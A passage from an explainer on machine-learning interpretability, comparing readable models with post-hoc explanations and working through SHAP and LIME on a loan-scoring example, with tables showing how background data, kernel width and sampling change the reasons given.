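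Erickson and colleagues also used the data sets as they found them, without constructing better features. This leaves out the repeated cleaning and rethinking that, according to Rudin, makes readable models competitive. TabArena therefore doesn't refute her strongest claim, but it shows that a team cannot assume a readable model will lose little accuracy, particularly with few records, where Erickson and colleagues found foundation models strongest.

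### Readable models with needlessly long reasons

An interpretable model's own explanation can be correct and still contain far more than anyone needs. Marques-Silva cites evidence that decision trees, and even linear classifiers, can produce reasons with arbitrarily many redundant parts. Suppose the lender's tree checks credit history, then debt, then missed payments, and declines the applicant for a short history, high debt and a missed payment. That explanation accurately describes the tree's path, but the credit history is redundant because the tree would have declined her with a long one too. If the path had twenty steps and only two mattered, she might never find them.

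The remedy is to drop one condition at a time and check whether the rest still force the same outcome. High debt and a missed payment lead to a refusal whatever the credit history, so the condition on credit history is unnecessary. Dropping either of the other two conditions would allow some applicants to be approved, so both have to stay. A computer can do this quickly for any decision tree, and the result is exact.

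Marques-Silva goes further and wonders whether learning the best possible interpretable model has much practical value. It still has some for the lender, because staff can get a reliable reason from a readable tree by shortening a path by hand, while getting an equally reliable one from a complicated model requires specialised software and full access to the model.

### Relying on validation alone

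The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should matter more in medicine than whether anyone can explain how a system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues added that current post-hoc methods cannot be trusted to explain a decision about one patient. They share much of Rudin's distrust of these methods, but they recommend thorough validation where Rudin recommends interpretable models.

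Their position is strongest where no readable model is nearly as accurate and the outcome soon becomes known. The harm that a plausible but false explanation can do also supports their position.

Validation can miss errors that the test data share with the training data. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe a risk model that had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to suffer complications. Those patients did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Further records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, and a hospital that relied on the model might have withheld the treatment that lowered these patients' risk. A doctor who saw on a chart that the model associated asthma with lower risk could have objected immediately.

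The comparison with aspirin supports a more demanding test than a check against old records. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't, and a similar trial of the asthma model in use could have exposed the mistake. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the applicant refused because of a stranger's missed payment in their file will not appear as an error in any accuracy figure. To measure such errors, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse.

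An overall accuracy figure also doesn't let her point out that the missed payment wasn't hers. A readable model needs validation as much as any other. The cardiovascular study's title attributes inflated accuracy to leakage, where features reveal the answer, and leakage can affect an EBM as easily as a neural network.

### How to decide

The choice depends on five things, and a team can settle them in this order.

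1. **Stakes.** If mistakes are cheap and soon come to light, as in sorting post, validation is enough. If a mistake can cost someone a loan, medical treatment or their freedom, the team should continue.

2. **Data type.** With a table of meaningful features, the team should try readable models first. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, then moving to GAMs and measuring what each step gains. Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of interpretable methods on 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, so it is worth trying several. With images the options are fewer, although Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, at roughly the accuracy of the original black box. Interpretable language models are a separate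 problem.

3. **Measured accuracy gap.** The team should run the best readable model and the best complicated one on the same unseen cases and count decisions as well as comparing AUCs. Suppose that they disagree on 120 of 10,000 past loans, and that the complicated model is right about 70 of these and the readable one about 50. The complicated model then gains 20 correct decisions in 10,000, which the lender can weigh against the cost of refusals that nobody can explain. Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least requiring organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

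4. **Access to the model.** A team that has the complicated model itself can examine it, freeze a version and perhaps compute exact reasons. A lender that can only submit applications and receive scores has to rely on methods that work from outside, and the vendor may change the model at any time. A small accuracy gap then favours replacing it, provided that the lender has enough repayment records to train its own.

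5. **Who needs reasons.** Besides the global account that engineers want and the short, true reason that the applicant needs, a loan officer needs to know what the model leaves out, so that she can take it into account herself. If the accuracy gap is large enough to justify the complicated model and people still need reasons, the lender should keep the model and add post-hoc explanations, but it has to test them before anyone relies on them.

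## Explaining a decision with SHAP

A lender that keeps the vendor's model still has to tell the applicant why she scored 0.75. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between her score and a reference score among her three features. The reference is another applicant's score or the average score of several. Researchers agree on the formula for dividing the difference but disagree about whom to compare her with and how to treat a feature as unknown, and either choice can change the reason the lender gives her.

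### From players to features

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a group's earnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is present. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the problem with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the employees arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in profit on arrival. That credit depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of arrival:

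φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of player i, n is the number of players, and the sum covers every group S that does not include i. The value v(S) is what group S earns alone, so the second bracket is what i adds by joining. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, this probability is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two.

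*shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of that name, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first applying Shapley values to predictions, in 2010. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named SHAP and showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number per feature. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is what they earn. The value v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. The vendor's software doesn't accept forms with blanks, so SHAP fills each blank from the background data and averages the resulting scores.

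Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole amount (efficiency).
- Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share (symmetry).
- A player who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy).
- If two games are added together, each player's shares are added too (additivity).

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three conditions. Local accuracy means the base value and the attributions add up to the prediction. Missingness means a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group of other features as before, its attribution doesn't fall.

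These conditions govern how SHAP divides the v(S) values, but not how those values are calculated. Chen, Covert and colleagues therefore warn against confusing these conditions with conditions on the model itself. With some methods of filling in missing feature values, a feature that the model never uses can still change v(S) and receive credit.

### Dividing the applicant's score

The simplest reference is an applicant with none of the three problems (D = M = H = 0). To find v(S), the lender's staff enter the actual applicant's values for the features in S and 0 for the others.

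| Known features | Values entered (D, M, H) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 1, 0, 0 | 0.30 |
| M | 0, 1, 0 | 0.20 |
| H | 0, 0, 1 | 0.15 |
| D and M | 1, 1, 0 | 0.70 |
| D and H | 1, 0, 1 | 0.35 |
| M and H | 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
| D, M and H | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |

High debt adds 0.20 if the missed payment is still unknown and 0.50 if it is already known. A missed payment adds 0.10 or 0.40, depending on whether the debt is known. With Shapley's weights, the attributions are:

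D: 1/3 × 0.20 + 1/6 × 0.50 + 1/6 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.35

M: 1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.40 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.25

H: 0.05, because it adds 0.05 to every group

They sum to 0.65, which is 0.75 − 0.10. On this comparison, the main reason for her score is her debt.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof that no other division meets Shapley's four conditions. The lender's formula is simple enough to show how the proof works. Additivity allows staff to divide each term separately. The terms 0.20D, 0.10M and 0.05H each involve one feature, so each amount goes to that feature. In 0.30DM, the credit history plays no part and gets nothing, while debt and the missed payment are interchangeable, so each gets 0.15. The totals are again 0.35 for debt, 0.25 for the missed payment and 0.05 for the credit history. The equal split comes from the symmetry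 condition, since nothing in the vendor's model makes debt responsible for exactly half of the joint effect, and the attributions don't reveal that a joint effect exists.

### How the background data change the reason

Now suppose that half the background cases have high debt and none has a missed payment or a short history. Their average score is (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20. Every group that includes D keeps its value, because staff enter D = 1 for every background case. The other values rise from 0.10 to 0.20 with nothing known, from 0.20 to 0.45 with M, from 0.15 to 0.25 with H, and from 0.25 to 0.50 with M and H.

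The attributions are now 0.175 for D, 0.325 for M and 0.05 for H, which sum to 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. The missed payment has replaced the debt as the leading reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how to break down a SHAP result computed against a set of background cases. Its attributions are the average of the attributions computed against each case separately.

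| Compared with | Reference score | High debt | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with no problems | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| An applicant with high debt only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.05 |

High debt gets 0 in the second row because it cannot explain why she scored higher than someone who also has high debt. All three rows are correct answers to different questions. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing reference cases that suit the question and checking how much the values behind each average vary. The 0.175 for debt, for example, is the average of 0.35 and 0, and no single comparison gives that figure.

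A feature value that is common in the background generally gets little credit. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals company whose model recommends only applicants who are both male and good at lifting. The model treats the two requirements identically, but 90% of the applicants are male and only 50% are good lifters. For a man who can lift, the version of SHAP that ignores correlations gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. Someone who reads these numbers as the importance of each requirement would badly underestimate how much the model depends on sex.

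A lender could exploit this by choosing whichever background produces the most convenient reason, so it should choose one before looking at any refusals.

### Two ways to treat an unknown feature

So far, staff have filled in unknown features without regard to the known ones. This is *marginal* SHAP, which some papers call interventional. *Conditional* SHAP, also called observational, fills in the unknown features only with values that occur together with the known ones.

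A duplicated feature shows the difference. Suppose the application form has a second missed-payment field, supplied by another credit bureau. The two fields always match, and the model doesn't use the copy. For simplicity, assume everyone in the background has high debt and a short history, and half have missed a payment. Half score 0.35 and half 0.75, so the average is 0.55, and SHAP divides the 0.20 between that average and the applicant's score of 0.75. Debt and credit history get none of it because everyone in the background has the same values for them as the applicant.

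| Known missed-payment fields | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The original | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The copy | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the marginal version, entering the copy has no effect because the original is still 0 in half the cases, so the original gets the full 0.20 and the copy gets nothing. In the conditional version, a 1 in the copy means the original must also be 1. Whichever field is entered first raises the value to 0.75 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.10.

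Marginal SHAP measures how the model responds when its inputs change, while conditional SHAP measures how much learning each input's value would change a person's expectation of the score. For example, someone who learned only that the copy was 1 would be right to expect a higher score, even though the model ignores that field.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal values. They reason that the inputs cause the output, so measuring one input's effect means setting that input without changing the others. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also supports the marginal version over the conditional one.

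The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it makes the model score cases that could never occur. For example, it might combine "no open loans" from one person with "£30,000 owed on loans" from another. The model was not trained on such cases, so its score may be meaningless. *shapr* and *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) both raise this objection. Frye and colleagues trained a model to detect artificial outliers in which five of twenty features broke the usual pattern. The model detected every outlier, but marginal SHAP failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of the explanations even with very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed much less often. This test is close to a worst case for marginal SHAP, because mixing features from different cases breaks the pattern that the model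 was checking.

Marginal and conditional SHAP can each conceal a model's dependence on sex. In another of Merrick and Taly's examples, the removals company recommends all men and no women. Every good lifter in the data is male, so conditional SHAP gives lifting and sex equal credit, although the recommendation depends only on sex. Marginal SHAP concealed the dependence in an experiment by Frye and colleagues. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The altered network gave the same prediction as before for 98.5% of people. Marginal SHAP now gave sex no credit, while conditional SHAP explained the two networks similarly. Other features presumably still provided the altered network with much of the relevant information about sex.

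Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They favour marginal values for explaining one bank's model to an applicant. They trained a default model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. That result was almost inevitable, because the model was linear before its score became a probability. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is the amount that resetting the feature to its average removes from the score.

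The conditional version did better for learning about the world. In data on 1,000 genes, Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40, because the trained model often used only one of several genes that varied together.

Other papers propose compromises. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) keeps the marginal approach but restricts it to realistic inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features cause which others, but Chen, Covert and colleagues object that for most applications nobody has that knowledge.

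The lender should explain refusals with marginal SHAP values, since the applicant wants to know which of her details the model used. It should also check how many of the filled-in applications are impossible. If it suspects that the model is inferring a protected characteristic from other features, it should use conditional values as well.

### KernelSHAP

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Three features have 8 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, and staff would have to score each one with every background case. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, scores only a sample of the combinations and uses regression to estimate all the attributions together. It needs only inputs and scores, so the lender could use it on the vendor's software.

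The method fits a simple sum to the v(S) values:

g = φ₀ + φ_D z_D + φ_M z_M + φ_H z_H

Each z is 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it isn't. An ordinary regression would not generally give Shapley values. KernelSHAP weights each combination by

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where k is the number of known features and C(n, k) is the number of combinations of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and all the combinations, the regression gives exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when no feature or every feature is known, which forces the sum to match the reference score and the prediction. With ten features, a combination with one known feature weighs 70 times as much as one with five.

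With the lender's three features, the other six combinations have equal weight. The best fit is 0.10 + 0.35z_D + 0.25z_M + 0.05z_H, whose three coefficients are the attributions calculated earlier. It matches the applicant's score of 0.75 exactly, but for someone whose only problem is high debt, it gives 0.45 where the model gives 0.30. The fit is off by 0.15 for four of the eight combinations. The attributions describe the applicant's score relative to the reference, and staff can't use them to predict anyone else's.

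Sampling 2,000 combinations, with 100 background cases for each, requires 200,000 scores for a single explanation. If the vendor charged one cent per score, that explanation would cost $2,000. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same application can also give different results. With ordinary random sampling, halving the typical error requires about four times as many samples.

Pairing reduces the error with little extra computation. Whenever the software draws a combination, it also draws the opposite one, for example M and H together after D alone. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several sampling methods on boosted-tree models, for which they could calculate the exact answers. The paired version of KernelSHAP was the most efficient with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that drew more samples for the features with the most variable effects did better, probably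 because many of the features hardly affected the prediction, so their attributions settled quickly.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. It works on single trees, random forests and boosted trees such as XGBoost. It requires access to the model's trees, so a lender that can only request scores cannot use it.

Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal values exactly. It compares the applicant with one background case at a time. Wherever the two would take different branches, the path depends on whether the feature at that branch is known. Suppose a tree tests debt and then missed payments, and the background case has neither problem. The applicant reaches the 70% endpoint only if both features are known, and the 20% endpoint only if the missed payment is known and the debt isn't. The algorithm can therefore calculate each endpoint's contribution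 without trying every combination of known features. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background cases.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no separate background data. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the method follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that took it. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of endpoints per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 64 endpoints and six levels each, that is about 1.15 million basic steps, whereas 30 features have more than a billion possible combinations.

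This version is meant to approximate conditional values, but the order of the tree's tests can distort the result. Suppose that 30 of 100 past borrowers had high debt, and that 15 of those 30 and 6 of the other 70 had missed a payment. The tree ignores credit history and returns a risk of 10%, 20%, 30% or 70%, as in the lender's earlier table. The average across the 100 borrowers is 22.6%. An applicant with high debt and a missed payment gets 70%, which leaves a difference of 47.4 percentage points to divide among the features.

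| Version | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal (interventional TreeSHAP) | 0.254 | 0.220 |
| True conditional | 0.208 | 0.266 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.312 | 0.162 |

Given that debt is high, path-dependent TreeSHAP follows the high-debt branch and correctly uses a 50% chance of a missed payment. Given only that the borrower missed a payment, it still uses a 30% chance of high debt, although 15 of the 21 borrowers who missed a payment had high debt. Features near the top of the tree therefore tend to get too much credit. Frye and colleagues saw this in a random forest that predicted drug use and conclude that TreeSHAP does not provide conditional explanations. Staff who switch between the two versions of TreeSHAP may mistake the change in explanations for a fault in the model.

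### Faster algorithms and conditional estimates

FastSHAP does most of the computation in advance by training a second neural network to produce attributions directly, so each later explanation takes one quick calculation. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that these attributions are imperfect and vary from one training run to the next. A lender that explains thousands of decisions a day might accept that, but it would do better to use a slower calculation for a single contested refusal. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) also describes SHEAR, a method that speeds up SHAP by considering only a selected subset of the other features.

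Conditional values are also hard to estimate because staff need to know what usually accompanies each set of known features. Averaging over matching cases fails when few cases match. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone in a data set will share. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also found conditional values highly sensitive to sparse data. Researchers can assume a bell-shaped distribution or train another model to estimate the missing information. They can't easily measure the error, though, because they rarely know the true values.

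*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies tabular foundation models to this task. These models need no training on each new table, so staff don't have to build a separate model for each combination of known features.

### Settings to choose

**What to explain.** The lender can use SHAP to explain either the applicant's score or the decision. To explain the decision, it counts a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. If it compares her with someone who has no problems, her debt and missed payment get 0.5 each and her short credit history gets 0. These values suit a refusal letter better than values for the score, because her short history raised her score but didn't affect the outcome.

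Some software explains the log-odds, the logarithm of risk / (1 − risk). On that scale, her attributions are 1.74, 1.23 and 0.32, which are not percentage points. Attributions on the probability scale can also confuse readers. In a heart-disease example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, one patient's attributions sum to −0.19, which they describe as a risk about 36% below average. The average was about 0.53, so the patient's risk was 19 percentage points lower, or 36% lower in relative terms.

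**Choosing background cases.** Approved applicants are a natural reference for the question "Why was I refused when others were approved?" If the lender uses its six approved types in equal numbers, debt gets a SHAP value of 0.283, the missed payment 0.217 and the short history 0.025. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider a large random selection safe. For a smaller one, they suggest grouping similar cases (clustering) so that the selection covers the range of the data. Staff should use real cases from each group, because averaging can produce an impossible case, such as one with half a missed payment.

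To explain a decision with SHAP, staff have to choose between marginal and conditional values, and between an exact algorithm and sampling. If they sample, they need to use enough combinations of features that the ranking of the reasons stops changing. They should report these choices with the attributions, as Sarpong and Commey recommend, and keep them in the decision log.

### Causes and changes

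A positive SHAP value for the missed payment means that it raised the model's output, not that missed payments cause people to default. Janzing and colleagues use "cause" only for an input's effect on the model's output, regardless of what causes what in the world. Losing a job, for example, may cause both missed payments and defaults, and the model may use the missed payments to predict the defaults.

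SHAP values also don't show what would change the outcome. The model scores the applicant at 0.75 with high debt and 0.25 without it, so it would approve her if she paid off her debt. But with the mixed background, high debt has an attribution of only 0.175. Subtracting that from 0.75 leaves 0.575, which is still above the threshold, so a loan officer might wrongly tell her that paying off her debt wouldn't be enough. The attribution is smaller than the actual drop in score because it averages in comparisons with people who also have high debt and includes only part of the joint effect. To find out what would get her approved, the officer should change one input and run the model again.

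## Explaining a decision with LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes thousands of random changes to a case, often several at once, reruns the model on each changed version, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method a year before SHAP appeared. Like KernelSHAP, LIME needs only inputs and scores.

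### The algorithm

LIME explains one prediction in five steps.

1. Perturb the case, which means making altered copies of it at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and keep the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a surrogate to the scores, usually a sum with only a few features, so that copies with larger weights count for more.
5. Read the surrogate's coefficients.

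The surrogate g is the one that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, L is the surrogate's error and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The error is a weighted sum over the copies z:

L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and the kernel width σ determines how quickly the weight falls as D grows. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the surrogate to K words by making the penalty infinite for any surrogate with more. Finding the best K words exactly is impractical, so they choose K words with lasso, a form of regression that reduces weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those words.

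How LIME perturbs an input depends on the type of data. For text, LIME deletes random words and gives the surrogate a list of which words remain, even if the model itself turns the text into vectors that people can't read. For images, it divides the picture into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and greys some of them out.

Table values can't be deleted, so LIME replaces them. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure for numerical features. The software divides each feature into four bins, each with a quarter of the training data. For every copy, it picks one bin per feature at random and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each value is in the same bin as the original, so an explanation might read "income between £20,000 and £30,000: −0.08". LIME samples each feature independently,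 so it can create impossible applicants, as marginal SHAP does.

### The applicant's score, near and far

The lender's three yes-or-no features allow only eight cases, so staff can fit the surrogate to all of them without sampling or a penalty. With equal weights, the best fit is again the additive formula closest to the vendor's:

0.025 + 0.35D + 0.25M + 0.05H

LIME's linear model gives the applicant 0.675, although the original model gives her 0.75. Its coefficients match her SHAP values when she is compared with an applicant with no problems, because both methods split a joint effect of two features equally. They would differ if three features had a joint effect. Unlike LIME, SHAP also requires the parts of the explanation to add up to her actual score.

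Now suppose that each feature that differs from hers multiplies a case's weight by 0.25. A case with one difference has a weight of 0.25, one with two differences 0.0625, and one with three about 0.016. The best fit becomes

−0.092 + 0.44D + 0.34M + 0.05H

which gives her 0.738. The coefficients for debt and the missed payment have risen because of their joint effect. Debt's coefficient is 0.20 + 0.30 × the weighted share of cases with a missed payment, and that share has risen from 50% to 80%.

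| Weight multiplier per changed feature | High debt | Missed payment | Short history | Surrogate's score for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.675 |
| 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.691 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.738 |
| Almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.750 |

The multiplier depends on the kernel width, σ. If D² is the number of changed features, a multiplier of 0.25 corresponds to a σ of about 0.85. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the effects of changing one feature at a time for this applicant. Paying off her debt would lower her score by 0.50, and removing the missed payment would lower it by 0.40.

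The usual measure of local fit is weighted R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. It is 0.89 with equal weights and 0.96 with the multiplier of 0.25. The narrower surrogate is less accurate further from the applicant, but that doesn't matter for explaining this applicant's score. For example, it gives someone with no problems a default risk of −9.2%, when the model gives 10%.

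### Settings that change the explanation

**Kernel width.** No row in the table is the correct one, and the default is closer to the first than many users would expect. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the default weight for tables is exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is the number of features in a different bin and ν = √(0.75d) for d features. With three features, each change multiplies the weight by 0.80. However many features there are, a copy that differs in all of them still has 51% of the weight of one that differs in none, so the default explanation is only loosely local.

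A much narrower kernel leaves too little data. With 30 yes-or-no features, a typical random copy changes 15 of them, so a multiplier of 0.25 would give it less than a billionth of the full weight. The coefficients would then depend on the few close copies. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, but the number of copies their proof requires rises steeply as the kernel narrows.

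The width can also change a coefficient's sign. Suppose that, in a different model, a missed payment raised the score by 0.10 for people with low debt and lowered it by 0.05 for people with high debt. For an applicant with a missed payment and high debt, the missed payment's coefficient would be 0.025 with equal weights, zero with a multiplier of 0.5 and −0.02 with a multiplier of 0.25. Garreau and von Luxburg show that coefficients can vanish at certain widths. An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), advises users not to rely much on the coefficients' size, because it depends on the width in a complicated way.

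**Sample count and seed.** The seed is the number that starts the software's random generator, and a different seed produces different copies. Using more copies reduces the seed's effect, but the number used varies widely between studies. The default for tables is 5,000, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their tests. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200, with a kernel width of 0.1. Two teams that both report "LIME explanations" may therefore have run very different procedures.

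*Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, keeping the superpixels the same but generating new random copies each time. Agreement on the order of the ten most important superpixels averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two variants that paint over the hidden patches instead of greying them out scored 0.852 and 0.723, so more realistic copies did not make the rankings more stable. Stability also varied with the model in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), where LIME's explanations on a German credit data set scored 0.791 for a random forest but only 0.636 for LightGBM. LIME was less stable than SHAP throughout that study.

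Staff can fix the seed so that the same application gets the same explanation every time. This helps them reproduce an explanation later, but it only hides the instability, since another seed might have put a different reason first. Staff should try several seeds before fixing one. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures the variation by averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of runs.

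**Number of features.** If the lender limits the applicant's explanation to one feature, the surrogate keeps high debt, still with a coefficient of 0.44, and drops the missed payment, even though the lender would have approved her if she had made that payment. With a limit of two, the surrogate drops only her short history, which had no effect on the decision. For text, a high limit may leave the reader with dozens of words that have tiny coefficients. Ledel and Herbold (2022), in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, planned to use ten features.

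**Discretisation.** Default LIME gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to everyone whose values fall in the same bins. If one bin covers incomes from £30,000 to £45,000 and the model treats people differently above £40,000, the explanation cannot show that difference. Two applicants who earn £29,900 and £30,100 can receive quite different explanations even if the model gives them the same score. Garreau and von Luxburg found that for models built from decision trees, which divide applicants at their own cut-off points, the bins can produce misleading artefacts.

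The bins also affect what a coefficient means. With a very wide kernel and p bins per feature, it equals

p / (p − 1) × (average score when the feature stays in its bin − average score over all copies)

For the lender's high-debt feature, which has two possible values, the result is 2 × (0.525 − 0.35) = 0.35. The two numbers in parentheses are averages over artificial applicants, whose features the software chose independently.

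For categorical features, the software draws each copy's category at random, according to how often that category occurs in the training data. If only 30% of past borrowers had high debt, about 30% of the copies would have it, and with a very wide kernel the missed payment's coefficient would fall from 0.25 to 0.19. The training data that staff supply can therefore change a LIME explanation, much as the background data can change a SHAP explanation.

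### Discretisation in SHAP and LIME compared

Developers often put a feature into bins themselves before the model receives it. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how this affects SHAP and LIME explanations. The model was a random forest that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel trained it once, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin without retraining the model. Patel used 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, for example, every age under about 41 became 29.2.

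Patel explained the same 120 predictions with the original ages and under all six binning schemes, running KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times on each. Patel switched off LIME's own binning, which would have put the original ages into bins as well. Patel also measured how much each explanation changed when only the seed changed. A change no larger than this noise floor could come from running the software again.

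| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Binning schemes where age's attribution changed by more than the noise floor | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Typical change, as a multiple of the noise floor | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
| Rank correlation between two runs on unchanged data | 0.997 | 0.944 |

The change in age's attribution, as a share of all attributions, was 3 to 14 times as large for SHAP as for LIME. But LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's from run to run.

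Binning hardly affected the model's predictions. At most 5.8% of the 120 people got a different predicted class, and the AUC fell from 0.9138 to 0.9097 at worst. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the scheme, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age changed by more than it would in almost any rerun. A team that checks only accuracy after changing its preprocessing would miss this, and a reader who looks only at the ranking probably would too, because the typical top three features stayed the same under every scheme.

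LIME's smaller response does not necessarily make it more robust than SHAP. Patel offers three explanations that the experiment cannot distinguish. First, SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so any change in the prediction must appear in them, while LIME's surrogate can absorb it in its constant term. Second, LIME fits a straight line to what is now a step function, which may smooth the steps away. Third, LIME's noise may hide a real effect. In the second and third cases, LIME would look stable only because it had failed to detect a change.

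The experiment covered one data set, one feature and one type of model, so the ratios may not apply to a lender's model. The design is also limited because Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, explaining the model with binned ages is exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person with a different age, against background cases with different ages. The change in SHAP's explanations may therefore have been correct, since the model received different input. The two methods also had unequal resources, with 1,500 feature combinations and 40 background cases for KernelSHAP and 5,000 copies for LIME.

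The most useful result for a lender is the noise floor, which takes only a few extra runs to measure. LIME's local R² could not replace it, because the median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, even under the scheme that changed LIME's attributions the most.

### Proposed repairs and their costs

Researchers have proposed so many versions of LIME that a survey, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), sorts them by the part of the method they change and the problem they address. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list thirteen earlier variants and related methods, along with a drawback of each. Several of them try to make the results more stable:

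| Variant | What it changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DLIME | Uses clusters of similar records instead of random sampling, so every run gives the same result | May miss subtle patterns in the model |
| S-LIME | Adjusts the number of copies until the explanation is stable | Works better for some types of model than for others |
| OptiLIME | Searches for a width that balances fit and stability | Needs much more computation |
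| BayLIME | Combines the samples with prior beliefs about the coefficients | Wrong beliefs bias the explanation |

A deterministic variant would stop the lender's staff from getting two different explanations for the same application, but the explanation they got could still be a poor approximation of the model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested ordinary LIME on neural networks using eight data sets and found that the average similarity between repeated runs was at least 0.98 out of 1 on every data set. The linear surrogate's average R², however, ranged from 0.24 to 0.89. On California house prices, stability was 0.999 but R² was 0.30, so the explanations hardly varied yet left out most of what the network was doing.

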